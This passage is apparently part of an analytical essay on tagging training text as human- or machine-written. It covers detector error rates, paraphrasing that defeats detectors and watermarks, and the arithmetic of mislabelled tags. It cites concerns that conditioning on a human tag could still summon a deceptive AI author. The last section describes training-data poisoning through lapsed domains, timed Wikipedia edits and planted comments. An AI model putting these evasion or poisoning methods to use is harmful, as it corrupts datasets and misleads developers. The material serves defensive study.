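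Length and formatting also affect how often detectors mistake human text for machine text. MELD's standard threshold, meant to flag 1 percent of human text, flagged 5.5 percent of human texts of up to 192 words. ModernBERT-Detect flagged up to 7.7 percent of human passages when Li and colleagues changed only the formatting, for example by adding headings or lists. Converting every text to one plain format before scoring reduced this to 0.8 percent.

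Rewritten machine text is harder to detect. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied 19 online tools that reword text, most of them marketed as "humanizers" for hiding AI use. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human text, GPTZero caught 99.7 percent of AI-generated academic writing before rewording and 60.0 percent afterwards. Masrour, Emi and Spero work for the company that makes Pangram, a competitor of GPTZero, and detectors have improved since the study. But Li and colleagues report a similar weakness in MELD, their own 2026 detector. Given a random machine text revised by expert editors and a random human text, MELD would rate the machine text as more likely to be machine-written about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Three other detectors scored between 51 and 69 percent.

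### A worked example

Suppose a crawl contains 300 machine-written and 700 human-written documents, and a detector catches 95 percent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the human-written ones.

- Of the 300 machine documents, 285 get the machine tag and 15 get the human tag.
- Of the 700 human documents, 14 get the machine tag and 686 get the human tag.

The human tag therefore covers 701 documents, of which 15 (2.1 percent) are machine-written. The machine tag covers 299 documents, of which 285 (95 percent) are machine-written.

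If the machine share rises to 60 percent and the detector stays the same, it misses 30 of the 600 machine documents and correctly tags 392 of the 400 human ones as human. Machine text now makes up 30 of the 422 documents tagged human, or 7.1 percent, more than three times the earlier share. The machine tag has become more accurate, since 570 of the 578 documents that carry it, or 98.6 percent, are machine-written.

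Both mislabel rates stayed the same. What changed was the mix of documents that the detector worked on. If m is the machine share of the crawl, c the share of machine text that the detector catches and w the share of human text that it wrongly flags, the odds of machine to human text under the human tag are

m / (1 − m) × (1 − c) / (1 − w)

The first fraction rises from 0.43 to 1.5 as the machine share goes from 30 to 60 percent. The second is 0.05 / 0.98 for this detector, or about 0.051. To keep the human tag as accurate as it was at 30 percent, the detector would have to miss only about 1.4 percent of machine text instead of 5 percent.

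The next table repeats the calculation with two weaker detectors. One catches 60 percent of machine text, as GPTZero did after the text was reworded. The other catches 87 percent of machine text and wrongly flags 17 percent of human text, the rates from Morloher and colleagues' Wikipedia test.

| Caught / wrongly flagged | Machine text under the human tag, 30% machine crawl | Same, 60% machine crawl | Machine text under the machine tag, 30% machine crawl | Same, 60% machine crawl |
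|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 2% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 95.3% | 98.6% |
| 60% / 2% | 14.9% | 38.0% | 92.8% | 97.8% |
| 87% / 17% | 6.3% | 19.0% | 68.7% | 88.5% |

The middle row is the most worrying for a developer. In a crawl that is 60 percent machine text, more than a third of the human-tagged documents would be machine-written if everyone reworded it. A developer who checked only the machine-tagged documents would miss this, because the machine tags would still look very accurate.

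A developer can improve the human tag by leaving doubtful documents untagged. In the 30 percent crawl, this could mean withholding tags from a middle band of detector scores. If that band contained 4 of every 5 missed machine documents and a tenth of the human documents that had passed, the human tag would cover 617 human documents and 3 machine ones, an error rate of 0.5 percent. The drawback is that the remaining human-tagged text would be the text the detector scores as most human.

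### Text by a person and a machine together

The arithmetic so far is based on each document having one author type, but much machine text appears in documents that people also worked on. Of the newspaper articles that Pangram flagged, 42.7 percent contained both human-written and AI-written passages, and at the three large national papers the share was about 86 percent. NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that 12.4 percent of the 2025 biomedical papers in one analysis had at least one passage that Pangram classed as AI-written.

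A single tag is always partly wrong for a document that mixes human and AI text. The usual solution is a cut-off, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary. The detector that Wolfrath and colleagues used flags an article when it probably contains more than 10 percent AI text, so a paper that is 85 percent human-written gets the same label as one written entirely by AI.

The alternative is to label spans, or even single tokens, and Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, propose a way to do this without labelled training examples:

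1. An existing detector's formula gives every token a score, based for example on how probable a language model finds it.
2. Single scores are very noisy, so the software averages each one with its neighbours and gives nearer tokens more weight.
3. It chooses the width of the averaging window separately for each token, widening it for as long as the wider average remains statistically compatible with the narrower ones.
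4. It picks the threshold that best divides the passage's averages into two groups, and labels one group human and the other machine.

The third step matters because a wide window gives a steadier average but may reach across the point where the author changes. Lu and colleagues tried the method on one abstract that a person and a language model had written together, and it labelled 94 percent of the tokens correctly, but one abstract is too small a test to show how accurate the method is in general. The fourth step divides any passage into two groups, even if one author wrote all of it, so a developer would first need to establish that a passage has two authors.

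With span labels, a developer could put a human tag before a reporter's paragraphs and a machine tag before a machine-written summary, much as Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences for toxicity. The tags would then mark where the author changes. Span labels would also keep the human parts of mixed documents, which a strict document-level rule would discard.

Methods that look for a boundary between human and machine text don't handle the most common kind of joint writing, in which a person drafts a sentence and a machine rewords it. The scientist may have supplied the claim and the machine the wording, so the sentence has no boundary to find. Li and colleagues ran MELD on sections from 1.3 million scientific papers posted on the preprint site arXiv. The share it flagged rose from 4.1 percent in 2023 to 25.4 percent in the first seven months of 2026. MELD rated machine polishing or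 paraphrasing as most likely for most of the flagged text, and classed less than 2 percent as generated from scratch.

Detectors can rarely tell whether AI generated a text or only translated or edited it. Evanko and Di Natale say that their tool could not, and authors outside English-speaking countries, who have more reason to use AI for translation and editing, were more than twice as likely to have flagged text. When Masrour and colleagues trained their own detector, they ran human essays through humanizers and labelled the results as human, though they granted that one could call such text AI-generated.

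Which label a text should get depends on what the tag is for. Hubinger and colleagues want a human author because they distrust the goals of an unknown machine, so they care about who decided what the text would claim. By that standard, a machine-polished paper would get the human tag, but an AI system's argument that a person had rewritten in their own words would not. Detectors classify text by its wording, so they would tend to label both the opposite way. A third tag for machine-edited text would at least keep the polished papers separate, though it would depend on detectors to distinguish machine editing from machine writing.

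### Watermarks

A watermark identifies machine text by a signal added as the model generates it, so there is no need to guess from style. In one well-known design, a secret key selects a new set of "green" tokens from the vocabulary at each step, and the model slightly favours them. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, unmarked text of 200 tokens will contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A marked text with 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above that average. A marked text four times as long with the same proportion of green tokens, 480 out of 800, is 5.7 above, so long texts are much easier to recognise than short ones.

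The watermark consists of word choices, so it survives copying, pasting and a crawler's conversion of a page to plain text, but not rewording. Masrour and colleagues tested SynthID, Google's watermark, on 1,000 marked texts of 200 tokens from a small Google model. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unmarked text, the test caught 87.6 percent of the marked texts. After a paraphrasing model rewrote them, it caught 5.4 percent, about the same rate as for unmarked text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent, it caught only 66.5 percent even before the rewriting. The researchers work for Pangram, which sells an alternative to watermarks, but they followed Google's published method and code.

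The larger problem with watermarks is that they cover only some machine-written text. Google applies SynthID to text from its Gemini app. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built a text watermark but had not released it, partly because rewording the text with another model could defeat it and partly because it might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can leave the watermark out. Even where a watermark exists, another company can test for it only if it has the key or the provider offers a checking service that can handle billions of pages.

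### Signed credentials and marking laws

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main standard for signed credentials. Software that creates or edits a file attaches a manifest, a list of statements about such things as which program made the file and whether it used generative AI. The manifest includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the signer secures the manifest with a cryptographic signature. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches.

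The standard was first developed for images, video and audio, whose files have room for such data. Document formats such as PDF can hold a manifest too. For plain text, the C2PA specification now describes a way to encode the manifest in invisible Unicode characters, which stay with the text when somebody copies it. But developers often strip invisible characters when they clean a crawl, as Li and colleagues do before they run MELD. If anyone edits even one word, the text also no longer matches the hash. A developer would have to check the credential on the original page and store the result before cleaning the text.

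A valid signature shows who signed the statement and that the text has not changed since, but the statement's accuracy still depends on the signer. A newspaper could sign an article as human-written in good faith without knowing that a guest contributor had used a chatbot.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can read and detect, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty began to apply in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July gave systems already on the market a grace period, which was still running in early October. Tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user wrote are exempt. A separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and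 somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The law therefore leaves much of the text written jointly by people and AI unmarked.

China's labelling rules have applied since September 2025 and are more specific. A service must put a visible notice at the beginning, end or another suitable place in generated text, and must identify the provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label them accordingly. The visible notice is ordinary text, so a crawler would keep it, which makes it more useful for tagging than metadata that the crawler discards. However, users can ask for output without the notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and anyone can delete the notice afterwards.

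### Certificates of human authorship

Some organisations mark human work instead. The Authors Guild, a US writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Authors register a title and promise that a person wrote the text, though minor help such as spell-checking is allowed. Websites can use the Not By AI project's badge if their owners estimate that people made at least 90 percent of the content.

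Both labels rely on the author's word, since neither organisation observes the writing. An author who registers a book under their own name with a trade body risks their reputation by lying, so the Authors Guild mark is probably better evidence than an ordinary byline. A badge that a site owner can paste onto any page adds much less evidence. Both labels cover very few documents, and most certified books are not on the open web. Certified books could still be useful for testing how often a detector wrongly flags recent human writing, which can't be measured on old text.

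### When there is no mark

If a developer tags every document without a readable machine mark as human, the accuracy of the human tag depends on how much of the machine text has such a mark. In the earlier example of a crawl of 1,000 documents, machines wrote 300. If no human document has a mark and the developer can read one on a fifth of the machine documents, 240 of the 940 documents tagged as human, or 26 percent, are machine-written. If the developer can read marks on four-fifths of the machine documents, the figure is 8 percent.

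That share stays low for several independent reasons. Some providers don't mark text, some users reword it, crawlers discard metadata, the laws exempt much of the text written jointly by people and AI, and nobody controls open-weight models. Declarations of AI use are also incomplete. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of an ophthalmology journal, found them in 28 of 633 articles and warns against using the presence or absence of a statement to infer how many authors used AI.

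A missing watermark and a low detector score together are better evidence of human authorship than either alone, but machine text that escapes one check will often escape the other, because rewording removes watermarks and also lowers detector scores. For recent text, the safest rule is to tag a document as human only when there is some positive evidence of a human author, and to leave the rest untagged or tag their authorship as unknown. That rule would leave most of the recent web without a human tag, and anyone who wanted to pass machine text off as human would then try to fake the positive evidence.

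## How wrong labels limit a request for a human author

Some documents tagged as human-written came from machines, and a perfect predictor would account for this when a prompt contains the tag. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how these errors affect such a predictor, and use the result as a benchmark for real models.

### The odds of a machine author

Let s be the machine-written share of the training data, e the share of machine text that carries the human tag, and d the share of human text that carries the machine tag. Let c be the content of the prompt after the tag, and let

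L = p(c | machine) / p(c | human)

so that L is how many times likelier the content is to come from a machine than from a person. The odds that a machine wrote a document with a human tag and content c are then

s / (1 − s) × e / (1 − d) × L

The product of the first two factors is the previous section's odds that a text tagged as human is machine-written, and L accounts for the evidence from the content. For that section's first detector and a crawl that is 30 percent machine-written, s = 0.3, e = 0.05 and d = 0.02, so these odds are about 0.022.

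| L | Probability of a machine author, no tag | Probability of a machine author, human tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 81% | 18% |
| 46 | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 98% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 96% |

The tag works well on a neutral prompt but barely helps when the prompt implies work that machines produce a thousand times as often as people do.

Even when labels are at least 95 percent accurate for both human and machine documents, the human tag can be wrong on nearly all the outstanding technical papers that carry it. Suppose a corpus holds 700,000 human documents and 300,000 machine documents, and that one machine document in 1,000 is an outstanding technical paper but only one human document in a million is. The corpus then contains 300 outstanding machine papers and, on average, 0.7 outstanding human ones. If the detector tags 15 of the 300 machine papers as human, about 15 of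 every 16 outstanding papers with a human tag came from a machine.

The tag divides the odds of a machine author by about 20 whatever the prompt contains, but evidence from the prompt can accumulate without limit. If each sentence of a long prompt is 1.2 times as likely in machine text as in human text, 21 sentences bring the odds to even.

On average, the model's own output doesn't raise the chance of a machine author in the same way. A perfect predictor that starts with a 2.1 percent chance of a machine author writes as a machine in 2.1 percent of its outputs. That is still a problem for anyone who needs many outputs. Hubinger and colleagues note that if each output has probability p of coming from a predicted deceptive AI, a user can draw only about 1/p outputs before expecting to get one from such an AI. At 2.1 percent, that is about 47 outputs, and the chance of at least one machine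 author in 100 independent outputs is 88 percent. They add that the outputs may not be independent. If the model is already sure who would write such a text, every output will have the same kind of author, and drawing more adds no risk.

To keep the probability of a machine author under 1 percent, the detector in the example could miss at most 2.3 percent of machine text at L = 1, and only about 1 machine document in 43,000 at L = 1,000. The other error rate, d, has little effect on the human tag. Raising d from 2 to 17 percent lowers the break-even value of L only from 46 to 39, whereas raising the machine share of the crawl from 30 to 60 percent lowers it from 46 to 13.

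### When the errors gather in the best text

The formula assumes that, given the true author, the tag doesn't depend on the content, so a detector that misses 5 percent of machine-written spam also misses 5 percent of brilliant machine-written papers. This is unlikely, because detectors do worse on machine text that expert editors have revised, and people are more likely to revise text they care about.

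If the errors are uneven, e has to be the miss rate for machine text with content c, not the overall rate. Suppose the detector still misses 5 percent of machine text overall, but misses half of the outstanding 1 percent. An ordinary test would show the same overall error rate. For outstanding text, however, the odds of a machine author are ten times higher, so they are even at L = 4.6 instead of 46, and at L = 100 the probability of a machine author is 96 percent instead of 69. If the detector also wrongly flags half of the best human writing, these odds roughly double.

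In *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, Na, Kim and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula for image generators whose training data includes some wrongly labelled pictures. These generators start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture of the class the user asks for, such as "cat". Under the same independence assumption, they prove that a generator trained in the usual way learns a mixture of the true classes for each label. The weight on each class is the probability that a picture with that label and that appearance really belongs to it.

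In a toy example, a label was right 80 percent of the time. While the picture was still mostly noise, the weights on the two classes stayed close to 80 and 20 percent. Near the end, the sample's appearance almost completely determined its class, and the label had little effect. Similarly, a label has more effect with a vague prompt than with a detailed one.

Na and colleagues' ordinary generators produced pictures of the wrong class when trained on wrong labels. Their corrected method also improved results on standard benchmark datasets to which they had added no errors, which suggests that those datasets already contain wrong labels. *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions* (2025) reports improving on their method by more than 10 percent on every measure of quality within a class. It tested labels changed at random to any other class and labels changed only to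 similar classes. The second kind of error is closer to errors in provenance tags, because the machine text that gets a human tag is the text that most resembles human writing.

### What a few leaked documents teach

Hubinger and colleagues foresaw that a model might doubt the metadata it is given. If it expects some labels to be wrong, it will stay uncertain about a document's source even when the prompt states one. They hope a prompt can include enough other evidence to overcome this doubt. They also advise developers to commit in advance to making all training metadata as genuine as they can, and to make that commitment obvious to the model.

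The commitment covers only training data. Every request for a human author uses a false tag, because no person will write the continuation. Hubinger and colleagues think this is acceptable if the model has learned to predict its training data rather than prompts. A model that had learned to predict any text resembling its training data might treat a tag in a prompt as a label that could be false.

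They are more pessimistic about removing machine text from the corpus. The hope is that the model learns never to predict an AI author, even though it knows that AI systems exist. If any machine text gets through, that rule no longer fits the training data and "thus becomes highly unlikely". The formula implies a less absolute result. A model could still learn that machine authors are rare under the human tag, which would work nearly as well as never predicting them on neutral prompts, but much worse on prompts that strongly suggest a machine.

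A model can learn a lot from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early model GPT-2 trained on English documents with occasional French phrases, and that its developers could still get basic French out of it. They also tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents that a classifier marked as medical, the largest model learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would have learned with a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed single tokens instead, it learned as much as an unfiltered model would have with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. The document filter left medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else.

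That experiment removed a subject and did not use tags, so it applies to authorship only by analogy. But the same sort of leak happens when a page has one machine-written section and a developer labels whole pages, because the section gets the human tag.

Even accurate labels would not remove every risk. Hubinger and colleagues note that a hostile superintelligence could persuade people to write text of its choosing, which would then be correctly tagged as human-written.

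### Do models learn how reliable a tag is?

The formula assumes that the model has learned the error rate of each tag. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether language models learn anything like this. They finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string, or alias. Some training documents were questions with answers, such as a question about what "xyz" did for a living, with the answer "queen". Others were definitions stating whom an alias stood for.

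Each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of six characters, so neither had any meaning before training. The experiment had two stages:

1. The model trained on questions and definitions together. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the second never did, so one might state that "abc" was Socrates when the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates.
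2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases for new people, some with the first tag and some with the second. These definitions were all true, and there were no questions, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned from the first stage how much to learn from each kind of document in the second, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new random tags. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

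They also varied how often the tags were right. In this version of the first stage, a fraction α of the definitions with the reliable tag were true, and the same fraction of those with the unreliable tag were false. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them and learned definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. The gap between the tags grew as α rose, which is the direction the formula predicts.

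At α = 0.95, however, the model learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one. Questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions, but the tag's overall accuracy had more influence. The model therefore treated the false 5 percent of definitions with the reliable tag much like the true 95 percent. A perfect predictor would have given more weight to the answers. One likely reason the model didn't is that the answers were in separate documents, and models are poor at combining facts across documents.

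The result is fairly general, appearing in Llama 2, the larger GPT-Neo models, a small language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and an image classifier. Among models of the same family, it first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. It weakened when the researchers trained the model on larger batches of documents. In direct questions about names, it vanished when the definition gave the name before the alias.

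Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation. One idea is that the first stage moves the model to a point where an update on a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to related questions, and their measurements of the updates give this some support. Another is that the model stores the two kinds of definition differently and later retrieves mainly one kind. But when the model was answering a question about an alias, a classifier could not identify from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced that alias, which is evidence against a simple version of the second idea.

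For provenance, the experiment supports one part of the formula, that a model can learn a tag's reliability from the data alone. The researchers stress that this evidence comes from toy data and further training. The tags also marked statements as true or false, not authors as human or machine. The experiment measured what the model absorbs from tagged documents, but it did not test tags in prompts, which is how a request uses them.

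### Reliability that the text only claims

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) helps explain where a tag's influence comes from. It interprets implicit meta-learning as the model inferring how reliable a source is from whether training data agrees or disagrees with it. Under that interpretation, a source that merely looks reliable should gain little influence.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that asserted false facts. Some versions of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, some cited plausible fictional ones, and some cited none. These differences had little effect on how strongly the models came to believe the facts. Replacing technical language with everyday language had a larger effect, and somewhat lowered belief on some tests.

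Explicit warnings can do even less. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. A machine tag containing only a warning such as "do not trust this" may therefore do little to stop a model from learning what follows. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random strings contained no warning, but they were used consistently across many documents.

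Models also respond badly to reliability stated in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a predictor's answer and its stated accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a model should ignore a predictor with 25 percent accuracy, which is no better than random guessing, and rule out the answer of a predictor with 0 percent accuracy. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1 percent than when it was 5 percent.

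*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that answers attributed to human experts influenced language models more than answers attributed to other language models. The experiment assigned right and wrong answers to both sources at random, so the effect came from the description alone. As stated in the paper, this measures how models respond to a label's wording, not whether they have learned how reliable a source is. A tag that contains the word "human" may bring in such associations, helpful or harmful, in addition to what the model learns from the tagged documents.

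Models mostly have to judge sources without tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that language models struggle to tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones in a prompt. It suggests this is unsurprising because pretraining mixes documents from all kinds of sources without metadata, leaving a model little to go on except style.

These results give no reason to expect real models to follow the formula closely, but they suggest that a model's response to a tag depends much more on how the tag was used in training than on the tag's literal meaning. A developer should therefore measure the effect of a human tag directly instead of inferring it from label accuracy.

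### An exceptional person or a wrong label

Someone who asks for outstanding work with a human tag may also get a better result than the worked example suggests, because the model could conclude that the author is exceptional rather than that the label is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues mention a related possibility in a footnote. A model given unusually good alignment research from the present day might infer a world in which the whole field is further along. The text would be less surprising in that world, so the model would not need as strange an explanation for it.

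The formula already accounts for exceptional people, since p(c | human) includes them. If one human document in 10,000 were an outstanding paper, instead of one in a million, L would be 10 and the probability of a machine author would be 18 percent. The disagreement is therefore about how a real model estimates probabilities for documents it has rarely or never seen. The million-document corpus contains, on average, less than one outstanding human paper. If the prompt asks for work that no document contains, the estimate depends entirely on how the model generalises.

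A model could learn to write like a person whenever the human tag is present, or it could learn to discount the tag. The first is the easiest lesson from the many ordinary documents in which the tag goes with human writing. The result at α = 0.95, where a tag's record outweighed contrary evidence, also supports this outcome. But a large model can learn from rare documents too, as GPT-2 did with French. If even a few outstanding papers with human tags show signs of machine authorship, the model must discount the tag to predict them well.

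An experiment could separate the two outcomes. The previous sections described a corpus in which researchers generate the machine text themselves, so that they know every author. To this they could add:

- **A skill that machines have and people rarely do**, such as solving a certain kind of puzzle, so that a skilled solution has an L of about 1,000.
- **A harmless habit that only the machine author has**, such as a particular false belief about an invented city, which comes up in ordinary machine documents as well as in skilled ones. The habit shows which author the model is imitating.
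- **Several versions of the corpus** that differ only in how many machine documents carry the human tag.

They would train one model on each version, put the human tag before a skilled solution, and count how often the continuation shows the machine's habit. If the model behaves like the perfect predictor, the count should follow the formula. With s and d as before and L = 1,000, the probability of a machine author is 4 percent when one machine document in 10,000 has the wrong tag, 30 percent when one in 1,000 does, and 96 percent when one in 20 does. If the model instead predicts the text of an exceptional person, the count should stay low in every version.

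In another version of the experiment, the researchers could mislabel only unskilled machine documents as human, so that no skilled machine solution carried the human tag. A perfect predictor that knew this would treat the tag as fully reliable on skilled text. If the model still wrote as the machine, the wrong tags on ordinary text would have weakened the tag's effect on skilled text, and errors in low-value documents would matter more than the formula implies.

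### Leaving doubtful documents out of the human tag

In the formula, the tag's contribution is the share of machine text that gets the human tag divided by the share of human text that gets it. A developer can lower this ratio even if many human documents lose the tag. If half of the human documents lost their human tag, that alone would double the odds that a document with the tag is machine-written. The change would still lower the odds overall if it also removed the tag from more than half of the machine documents that had it.

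The simplest way to do this is to put an "unknown" tag on the doubtful middle band of detector scores, which the previous section left untagged. Lowering the detector threshold has a similar effect. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is highly sensitive to wrong labels, but that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if its threshold is low enough and the model trains with enough compute. A second check with independent errors would work even better. The table compares these options for the same crawl. The error rates for the low threshold are invented for illustration, and the second check has the same error rates as the first.

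| Rule for the human tag | Machine and human documents under it, per 1,000 | L at even odds | Machine author at L = 100 | Machine author at L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector (misses 5%, wrongly flags 2%) | 15 and 686 | 46 | 69% | 96% |
| Same, with a doubtful band marked "unknown" | 3 and 617 | 206 | 33% | 83% |
| Low threshold (misses 0.5%, wrongly flags 50%) | 1.5 and 350 | 233 | 30% | 81% |
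| Two independent checks | 0.75 and 672 | 896 | 10% | 53% |

None of these rules makes the human tag safe at L = 1,000. The table also assumes that errors are equally likely in good and bad text and that the two checks are independent, but a detector and a watermark are not independent.

A model learns what an "unknown" tag means from the documents that carry it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked a model direct questions about names, it did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two training stages. Still, a developer can't assume that a new tag is neutral. If developers mark only ambiguous pages "unknown", the tag will come to mean ambiguous pages, just as a web address in Gao and colleagues' experiments came to stand for a group of documents.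 Marking a random sample of clearly human and clearly machine pages "unknown" as well would avoid this. It would also give the model practice at inferring the author from the text, an ability that Higuchi and colleagues found to be weaker on short prompts after training with detailed tags.

### Graded tags

A developer can also keep the doubtful documents and record how doubtful they are. In the same example, the developer could split the 701 documents that passed the detector between two tags, one for the 617 human and 3 machine documents with the clearest scores and one for the remaining 69 human and 12 machine documents. A user who wanted a human author would ask for the first tag and get the same odds as if the doubtful documents had been tagged "unknown". The model would also learn that the second tag is wrong about 15 percent of the time.

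Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with α is encouraging because the model's response to a tag varied gradually with how often the tag was right. Writing the confidence into the tag as a percentage is less promising, given how Gemma and Qwen responded to stated percentages. With a separate reserved token for each grade of confidence, the model would learn each token's reliability from the documents.

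Graded tags also raise the risk that a request for a human author produces text with the features a detector scores highly, and using more grades leaves fewer documents in each one.

### A small set of audited labels

Checking some labels by hand, or with better evidence than a detector provides, helps in three ways. First, a developer could measure the error rate by running the labelling rule on text known to be machine-written and counting how much of it gets the human tag. An audit of 1,000 such documents would measure a rate of 5 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 43,000 would take about 130,000 documents with no errors.

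The second is to correct for the errors during training. Na and colleagues' method for images does this by training the generator so that a weighted mixture of its predictions for the true classes matches the wrongly labelled data. Adapted to text, the model would have one prediction for a true human author and one for a true machine author, and the mixture for a document with a human tag would be

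p(next token | human tag, context) = w × p(next token | machine, context) + (1 − w) × p(next token | human, context)

where w is the probability of a machine author that follows from the odds formula. Na and colleagues prove that a fixed weight does not work, because w has to change with the content. Their method needs an estimate of how often each label is wrong, which they obtained from the wrongly labelled data itself and which an audit could measure directly. A user could then ask for the human prediction alone.

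In principle this removes the limit in the table, since the request would no longer include the mislabelled documents. But it still relies on the independence assumption, and it can't make up for missing examples. Where 15 of every 16 outstanding papers under the human tag are machine-written, w is close to 1, and the human prediction gets almost no training on outstanding work. Its output there would be a guess about how an exceptional person writes.

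The third way is to give audited documents a tag of their own. If people wrote all of them, the tag is perfectly accurate, but the model has to learn that from a small sample. Suppose a learner starts out treating all error rates for the tag as equally likely, then sees n documents with the tag, all by people. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should put the odds that the next tagged document is an error at 1 to n + 1. After 1,000 audited documents, a prompt with L = 1,000 would bring the odds of a machine author to about even. After 10,000, the probability of a machine author would be 9 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take about 99,000 audited documents.

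Hubinger and colleagues' advice about an obvious commitment could help here. A model that had also learned from other documents how carefully the auditors worked would start with some expectation of the tag's accuracy, and could rely on the tag after fewer examples. It is untested whether a model can apply what it learned about auditors to the tag, and *Believe It or Not* gives some reason for doubt, since attaching respected names to claims did little to make models believe them.

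The easiest machine text to collect for an audit is text that a developer generates in bulk with a simple prompt. Detectors catch nearly all of it, so an audit built on it would report a very low error rate and miss the edited, ambitious work where errors are probably most common. The sample should therefore include plenty of machine text that people have carefully revised, and the developer should report the error rate for that text separately.

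## Forged provenance in the training data

A detector's accidental mistakes fall wherever it is weak, but a spoofer chooses which machine-written texts get the human tag and can concentrate them on the one subject where they want to change what a model writes. This can be almost invisible in the overall error rate.

In the previous section's crawl of a million documents, 15,000 of the 300,000 machine-written ones carry the human tag by mistake. Suppose a forger adds 250 machine-written articles on one obscure subject, and the labelling rule tags them all as human. The share of machine text with the human tag rises from 5.00 to 5.08 percent, and a random audit of 1,000 machine documents would include fewer than one of the forgeries on average. But if the crawl had 1,000 human-tagged documents on that subject, 20 of them machine-written, the machine share among them rises from 2 to nearly 22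 percent. On a subject with only ten human-tagged pages, it rises to at least 96 percent. The odds formula then needs the miss rate for that subject, as it does whenever errors are uneven.

The developer attaches the tag, so a forger fakes the evidence that the developer's labelling rule relies on, such as an address, a name, a watermark or a signature.

### Addresses that change hands

Many published datasets are lists of web addresses, not copies of the pages, so everyone who uses one downloads the pages again, sometimes years later. In the meantime some domains lapse, and anyone can buy them. The old address is still on the list, but the new owner controls what is downloaded from it.

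*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten image datasets, each distributed as a list of links, an attacker could control by buying lapsed domains. For $60 a year or less, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of each dataset. Older datasets were more exposed, with lapsed domains holding about 6.5 percent of one from 2010, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent of three from 2023. The researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had used the attack and found none.

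These datasets contain images, and the attacker could not change the captions. Provenance tags could be wrong if a developer downloads text from an old list of URLs and treats the domain as evidence of who wrote it. If a defunct local newspaper's domain had a new owner, the tag would still name the newspaper, whatever the page now contained.

Wikipedia has a different weakness. It forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when the copying process would reach most articles, and they found that about a third of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that well-timed edits could put false text into 6.5 percent of English articles. In other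 languages the median was 8.2 percent and the maximum 25.3 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Even so, a Wikipedia address is good evidence of quality mainly because other editors review the text, and a well-timed edit can be copied before that review happens.

The makers of six datasets have responded by publishing a hash of each picture, so that anyone downloading the pictures can discard files that have changed. Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download program. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared still had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

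### Text on other people's pages

A forger can also add text to a page that somebody else owns. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, 3.4 percent had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with their own text in saved copies of those pages, then ran standard cleaning software. The text extractor kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those were on pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares suggests that a planted comment would reach the corpus from about 0.13 percent of the crawled pages.

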